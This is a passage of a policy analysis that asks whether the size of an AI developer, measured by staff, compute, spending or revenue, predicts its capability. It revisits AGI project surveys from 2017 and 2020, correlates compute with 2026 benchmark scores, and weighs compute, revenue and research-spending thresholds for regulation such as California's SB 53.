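A range of scores is easier to defend than a single score, and sometimes it is narrow enough to be useful. By the central estimates, OpenAI had about 1.2 times as much research compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and it had about 1.5 times as many employees in March 2026. Its combined inputs were therefore between 1.2 and 1.5 times Anthropic's for every value of *s* and every choice of weights. Anthropic could have matched OpenAI's capacity only by being at least 1.2 times as efficient. Errors in the data widen the range. If Anthropic used 60% of its compute for research, Epoch's 90% interval for its total compute implies 0.5 to 1.0 million H100e of research compute. Even if the figure for OpenAI is exact, OpenAI's combined inputs could then have been 0.8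 to 1.7 times Anthropic's. The headcounts are also imprecise because they include people who do no research.

A profile, which lists the factors separately, requires even fewer assumptions. Epoch AI keeps its database of 11 AI companies in this form, with separate tables for revenue, funding, staff and compute spending, and a confidence rating for each figure. The database has 74 records of revenue but only 14 of compute spending, so users can see where the evidence is thin. They can look for each project's scarcest input if they think compute and researchers are complements, or add the two up if they think they are substitutes. With a single score, the index's builder has already made that choice and has had to fill every gap in the data with a guess.

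## How well does a project's size stand in for its capacity?

Fitzgerald and colleagues used size because they couldn't measure capacity from public statements, and they warned that it might mislead. Outsiders can now check whether it does by seeing what became of the projects that were largest in 2020, and by comparing the sizes of today's leading projects with the quality of their models. Meanwhile, legislators have started to use size to decide which developers must follow safety rules.

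### How the surveys measured size

In 2017 Baum judged each project's size informally, without fixed boundaries, and marked it "unspecified" where he found too little information. Fitzgerald and colleagues replaced this with five bands, based mainly on full-time staff:

| Band | Full-time staff (approximate) | Projects in 2020 | Of these, new to the 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 30 | 25 |
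| Small-medium | 5 to 15 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 13 | 2 |
| Medium-large | 30 to 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the 72 projects had about 15 full-time people or fewer. The last column shows that the first survey had already found all six of the largest projects. The list of large projects is therefore probably close to complete, while the count of small ones is a minimum.

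Fitzgerald and colleagues chose each project's size band by considering part-time staff, outside collaborators, publications, funding and "AGI accomplishments" as well as staff numbers. If a project listed no staff, they looked for its employees on LinkedIn. If a project also did other work, they tried to judge only the part concerned with AGI.

Counting accomplishments toward a project's size rating makes the measure partly circular, because large projects will then tend to be impressive by definition. This probably made little difference for the largest projects, since they had over 100 full-time staff, twice what the top band required. It matters more for a project with 28 people, which a few good results could lift into the next band.

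The top band also has no upper limit, so it does not show growth beyond its threshold. OpenAI was "large" in both surveys, although its staff had more than doubled since 2016. Ten projects did change band between the surveys, but Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute all ten changes to the new method. Today these bands would put every leading developer in the same category, although some have thousands more employees than others.

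### What became of the largest projects

By 2026 the six largest projects of 2020 had gone very different ways.

| Project | Band in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Large | Still a leading developer |
| DeepMind | Large | Merged with Google Brain in 2023 and builds Google's Gemini models |
| Human Brain Project | Large | Its ten-year European programme ended in September 2023 |
| Blue Brain | Large | Closed at the end of 2024 |
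| Microsoft Research AI | Medium-large | Microsoft built its main AI products largely on OpenAI's models |
| Vicarious | Medium-large | Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, bought it in 2022 |

The Human Brain Project cost about €600 million and involved hundreds of scientists across Europe. It produced EBRAINS, a set of shared databases and computing tools for neuroscientists, but it did not produce AGI. A non-profit organisation, the Open Brain Institute, has carried on some of Blue Brain's work of simulating brain tissue. Fitzgerald and colleagues included both projects because they treat a computer emulation of a brain as a kind of AGI. Neither project necessarily failed as neuroscience. But most of their people were studying the brain, so their size was a poor guide to how fast they could move towards AGI.

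These two projects also shouldn't count as separate failures of the proxy, because the neuroscientist Henry Markram started both and they shared a research strategy. If that strategy couldn't lead to AGI, a single mistake explains both failures, and the two projects make up half of the top band.

Vicarious had tried to build AGI for robots with methods inspired by the brain. Intrinsic paid about $100 million for it, less than investors had put in, and some of Vicarious's researchers joined DeepMind. In 2024 Microsoft set up a division called Microsoft AI under Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders. Microsoft remained important to AGI development, but mostly as OpenAI's investor and supplier, a role that couldn't be inferred from the size of its own research group in 2020.

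Most of today's leaders weren't among the largest projects in 2020. Of the eight developers with the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in August 2026, only OpenAI and DeepMind were. The others were absent or easy to overlook for several reasons:

- Anthropic didn't exist. A group of OpenAI employees left to found it in 2021.
- xAI (now SpaceXAI), Moonshot and DeepSeek didn't exist either. All three date from 2023.
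- Alibaba existed, but Fitzgerald and colleagues searched it carefully and found no AGI project. They had the same result for Amazon, Apple and four other companies.
- Facebook, now Meta, was on the list only through CommAI, a project of its research laboratory that was in one of the three smaller bands.

Half of the eight were therefore founded after the survey, so no measure of existing projects could have identified them. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they took some of its capacity with them, but their new company would have started in one of the lowest bands.

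Baum noted in 2017 that a small project can belong to a very rich organisation. All six projects he found in China were small, but some had parent organisations that could expand them quickly. The same was true of CommAI. The current size of such a project is a poor guide to the capacity it could have in a few years, because its parent can decide to spend much more.

Size still predicted today's leaders much better than chance. If CommAI counts as an ancestor of Meta's current laboratory, three of the 72 projects belonged to organisations that are among the eight leaders today. Only 412 of the 59,640 ways to choose three projects from 72 include at least two of the four largest, so if size had been irrelevant, the chance of such a good result would have been about 0.7%.

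The calculation makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because someone who knows the outcome can choose the definition of success. But it supports using size to cut a long list to a short one. An analyst in 2020 who watched only the four largest projects would have followed two of the most important developers of the next six years and ignored 68 others, almost none of which came close to the frontier. The same analyst would have missed Anthropic unless they repeated the search.

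The sample provides almost no evidence about ranking because all four projects had the same rating. Their most important difference was probably technical approach. OpenAI and DeepMind used deep learning, while Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project simulated brains.

### Size and scores in 2026

Better figures are available for today's leading developers, although many are still missing. The table below lists them with each developer's best ECI score in early August 2026.

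| Developer | Staff | Spending in 2025 | Compute at the end of 2025 (H100e) | Best ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4,500 (March 2026) | $34 billion | 1.74 million | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 6,700 (September 2025) | $16.8 billion (Alphabet's shared research and other central costs) | 1.58 million | 154.6 |
| Anthropic | 2,500 (December 2025) | $12.7 billion | 1.19 million | 162.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Just under 3,000 (October 2025) | No separate figure | 1.00 million | 154.3 |
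| SpaceXAI | No separate figure | No separate figure | About 0.6 million | 153.9 |

The figures for Anthropic's spending come from its prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, so operating costs were $12.65 billion. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that $7.3 billion of this went to compute and infrastructure. The figure for Meta's staff comes from press reports after the company cut about 600 jobs from the laboratory.

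A rank correlation measures how well one ordering matches another. It is 1 if the two are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of developers and *d* is the difference between a developer's two ranks. OpenAI was first in compute and second in score, so its *d* is 1. DeepMind's *d* is also 1, Anthropic's is 2, and Meta and SpaceXAI have the same rank in both lists. The squares add up to 6, which gives ρ = 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

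| Measure of size | Developers | Correlation with ECI | If one uncertain pair changes places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5 | 0.7 | 0.4 (Meta ahead of Anthropic) |
| Staff | 4 | −0.4 | 0.2 (Anthropic ahead of Meta) |
| Spending | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 (Anthropic ahead of Google) |

Compute matches the scores best, but five developers are too few to prove much. A random ordering of them would match at least this well about 12% of the time.

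The last column shows how easily each ranking could change. If the errors in the two compute estimates are independent, there is about a 3 in 10 chance that Meta's laboratory had more compute than Anthropic. Anthropic probably passed Meta's October headcount in early March 2026, so their ranking by staff depends on the month. Anthropic would rank above Google in spending if just over a quarter of Alphabet's $16.8 billion went to something other than AI research.

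The scores are uncertain too. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were within one ECI point of each other, and so were Anthropic and OpenAI. Depending on the true order within each group, the correlation with compute could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

The relationship between compute and model scores could also change within weeks. For the four developers other than SpaceXAI, the correlation between compute and ECI was 0.4 in August. By mid-October, Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's index with 58 points, followed by Meta with 56 and OpenAI and Google with 53 each. The correlation between these scores and the same compute figures is about −0.7, partly because OpenAI had shelved a newer model and the compute figures were almost ten months old by then. Compute is therefore not a reliable way to rank these four developers.

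### Which size?

The results also depend on whose resources the analyst counts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined compute of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in late 2025 at probably under 4 million H100e. Google alone owned about 5 million, and Meta owned 2.3 million. If an analyst counted all the compute Google and Meta own, instead of only their laboratories' shares, Google would rank first in compute and Meta second, and the correlation with ECI would fall from 0.7 to 0.1.

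Capital spending can mislead in the same way. Understanding AI reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft have no model among the eight leaders, but they supply much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

Staff numbers have become a weaker measure because AI systems do more of the work. Rai reports that Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Over roughly the same period, its quarterly revenue grew 86-fold and the code each engineer contributed per day grew more than 45-fold. Neither figure measures research progress, and revenue depends on customers as well as on research. But an analyst who measured Anthropic's growth by revenue would have got a figure about 15 times higher than one who measured it by staff.

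### When success comes before size

Even if larger projects had higher scores, that wouldn't prove that size produces good models, because good models also attract money. Financial Express gives Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.29 billion and operating costs were about $17 billion, which was more than Anthropic's operating costs for the whole of 2025. Customers were paying for models that Anthropic had built when it was much smaller.

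Anthropic took the top ECI score in June 2026, although it had ended 2025 with less compute and probably fewer staff than OpenAI or DeepMind. By the end of 2026 it was both very large and very good, so a comparison made then could suggest that size had been a good guide all along. A fair test must therefore use sizes from before the results. The table above uses sizes from December 2025, but this only partly solves the problem, because earlier successes had already helped to determine those sizes.

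OpenAI argued in an April 2026 memo to investors that "each new generation of infrastructure lets us train more capable models". It planned to have 30 gigawatts of compute by 2030 and expected Anthropic to have 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. Tangermann, who quotes the memo in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, dismisses this as boasting about brute force. The two figures are also for different years, so they are not directly comparable.

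The argument could still turn out to be right. By OpenAI's own figures, it had only about 1.4 times as much electrical power as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and a moderate difference in technique or management could outweigh that. If OpenAI had four times as much power, Anthropic would need to be four times as efficient to keep up.

### Telling the leaders from the rest

This suggests when size should work as a proxy. Suppose that a project's capacity is its size multiplied by its efficiency, and that large projects are no more or less efficient than small ones. The correlation between size and capacity, both on a logarithmic scale, is then

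correlation = σ_size / √(σ_size² + σ_efficiency²)

where each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely projects differ. Size is a good proxy if projects differ much more in size than in efficiency.

For the compute of the five leading developers, σ_size is about 0.4. The projects of 2020 differed far more. If nearly all of them fell within a 100-fold range, σ_size was about 1.15. Nobody knows how much efficiency varies, but the formula can be worked out for two possibilities:

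| Typical difference in efficiency (one standard deviation) | Five leading developers | Projects spread over a 100-fold range |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| A factor of 2 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

Size is a much better guide to capacity across the whole field than among the leading projects, even when efficiency varies equally in both groups. The leading projects are all huge, so differences in their capacity come mostly from factors other than size.

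Chinese developers complicate this conclusion. In August 2026 Moonshot and Alibaba had higher ECI scores than Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and DeepSeek was about level with those three. Epoch AI believes that the five American developers had the most compute. If all three Chinese developers had less compute than SpaceXAI, adding them to the comparison lowers the correlation between compute and ECI from 0.7 to about 0.3.

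The correlation fell because these three small projects were chosen for their high scores. The formula implies that including smaller projects should otherwise make size more useful. Hundreds of other small developers didn't score well, and adding them would raise the correlation again. Second Thoughts notes that hundreds of AI start-ups have raised at least $100 million each, and almost none has a model near the frontier.

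The Chinese scores also measure capability, which a follower can reach with fewer resources than a leader needs. A project much smaller than OpenAI may be able to stay a few months behind it without being able to overtake it.

Size is therefore more useful for ruling projects out than for ruling them in. A project without access to tens of thousands of modern chips is very unlikely to train the next leading model by present methods. A project that has them may still do badly, as Meta did with Llama 4. An analyst who wants to include efficient followers such as DeepSeek has to set the minimum size well below that of the five largest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) would in principle cover developers with fewer resources if their models are globally competitive. Its first edition covers only the five that Epoch AI thought had the most compute, so its data can't show how well size separates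 leaders from everyone else.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Legislators face the same choice when they decide which developers to regulate, but a mistake has larger consequences. A threshold set too high leaves a capable project without oversight, while one set too low makes small companies and universities pay lawyers to comply with rules that weren't meant for them.

California's SB 53 covers a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer counts as "large", and has additional duties, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York amended its RAISE Act to use similar thresholds.

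The case for counting operations is that developers can estimate them before training starts and officials can check them afterwards. The threshold of 10^26 operations also exempts almost everyone, because few start-ups and hardly any universities can pay for that much computation for a single model. At 15–35% of a chip's rated speed, it takes about 40 to 94 million H100e-hours, which cost about $70–160 million to rent at $1.70 an hour.

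A training threshold measures one model, not the project behind it. In early 2025, DeepSeek and its parent company may have had the equivalent of about 25,000 H100 chips. At 35% of their rated speed, those chips could have reached a threshold of 10^26 operations in just over two months. Training DeepSeek's V3 took only about a thirtieth as many operations, even though DeepSeek probably had the chips to pass the threshold.

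A compute threshold can also cover the weaker of two models but not the stronger. Llama 3.1 405B took enough operations to train that it passed the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but DeepSeek-V3, which scored slightly higher on the MMLU-Pro test, did not.

As methods improve, developers can get better performance from the same amount of training compute. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since then, a developer in October 2026 needed only about 4 × 10^24 operations to get the performance that took 10^26 in 2023. A fixed threshold covers more projects every year, because developers keep increasing their training compute, but it still misses some models whose performance would have required enough compute to be covered when the threshold was set.

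California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that used training compute and training cost to determine which models it covered. He argued that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses size to determine what it covers but imposes lighter duties.

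Defenders of such thresholds reply that they were never meant to measure danger or skill precisely. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. The EU AI Act partly works this way. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on criteria such as benchmark results or number of business users. California's threshold of 10^26 operations also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which covers some of the compute that newer methods use.

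### Revenue as a legal threshold

Revenue is even easier to check than training compute, because companies already report it for tax. A revenue threshold also protects a start-up that trains one expensive model but has no large legal department to handle the extra duties. California counts affiliates' revenue too, so a company such as Google cannot avoid those duties through a subsidiary with little revenue of its own.

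But revenue measures past sales, and a project can be very capable before it sells much. In 2024, Anthropic was one of the leading developers and had operating costs of about $3.4 billion, but its revenue was $386 million. California's threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so had the law been in force, Anthropic would have stayed below the threshold until January 2026, even though it earned $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025.

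Safe Superintelligence is a clearer example. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and had no product. A company that plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence could stay below any revenue threshold until the moment regulators would most want to know about it.

California's revenue threshold is reasonable for risks that come from wide use, such as fraud, because models with few customers can do less harm to the public. This reasoning doesn't apply to the theft of a model or accidents inside the laboratory. A better argument for the threshold is that it exempts smaller developers from only some requirements. Developers below it don't have to publish a full safety framework or send officials summaries of the risks from internal use. If they pass the compute threshold, they must still publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety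 incidents.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating developers instead of models, and they would measure a developer's size by its spending on AI research and development. Developers that spent more than a certain amount would come under the rules. Governments already do something similar with banks, which face stricter supervision once their total assets pass a set level.

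This comes closer to measuring capacity than either of California's tests, because it includes the experiments, staff and infrastructure that a developer can use for its next model. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Regulating the developer also makes sense for problems that aren't specific to one model, such as poor security or employees who can't safely report dangers. It also prevents a developer from avoiding the rules by training several models just below the threshold.

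The table below shows how the tests would have treated four developers, using $1 billion a year as an example of a spending threshold.

| Developer | Passes 10^26 operations? | Passes $500 million revenue? | Passes $1 billion research spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on its 2024 figures | Not published | No | Probably |
| Meta, with Llama 3.1 405B | No | Yes | Almost certainly |
| DeepSeek, with V3 | No | Not published | Unclear |
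| Safe Superintelligence, April 2025 | Not published | No | Unclear |

Anthropic would have passed the spending test if research accounted for at least 30% of its 2024 costs. The test would be less reliable for projects that are efficient or get their resources cheaply. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion, so the other two together spent less than about $730 million, and neither would have reached $1 billion through compute alone.

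The same budget also buys Google more compute than it buys a company that rents Nvidia's chips. Paying staff in shares makes budgets even harder to compare, because a rise in a company's valuation raises its recorded costs and could push it past the threshold without it doing any more research. A regulator could avoid this by leaving out share awards or counting only what the developer spends on research compute.

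Deciding what counts as AI research would be harder. Meta spends heavily on systems that recommend posts and advertisements. If this spending counted, the law would cover many companies that aren't trying to build anything like AGI. If it didn't, a company that does both kinds of work would have a reason to book its AGI project's experiments as advertising research. Auditors could limit this, as they do with research tax credits, but they would need to understand what the experiments were for.

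Combining tests can reduce the errors, depending on how the law combines them. California's SB 53 applies its full duties only to developers that pass both a compute and a revenue threshold, so a project escapes them if it falls below either one. A law that applied to developers above either a spending or a compute threshold would have covered Anthropic in 2025, and would cover a secretive laboratory as soon as it started a very large training run. It would also cover more companies that pose little risk. California will have to reconsider its choice soon, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.
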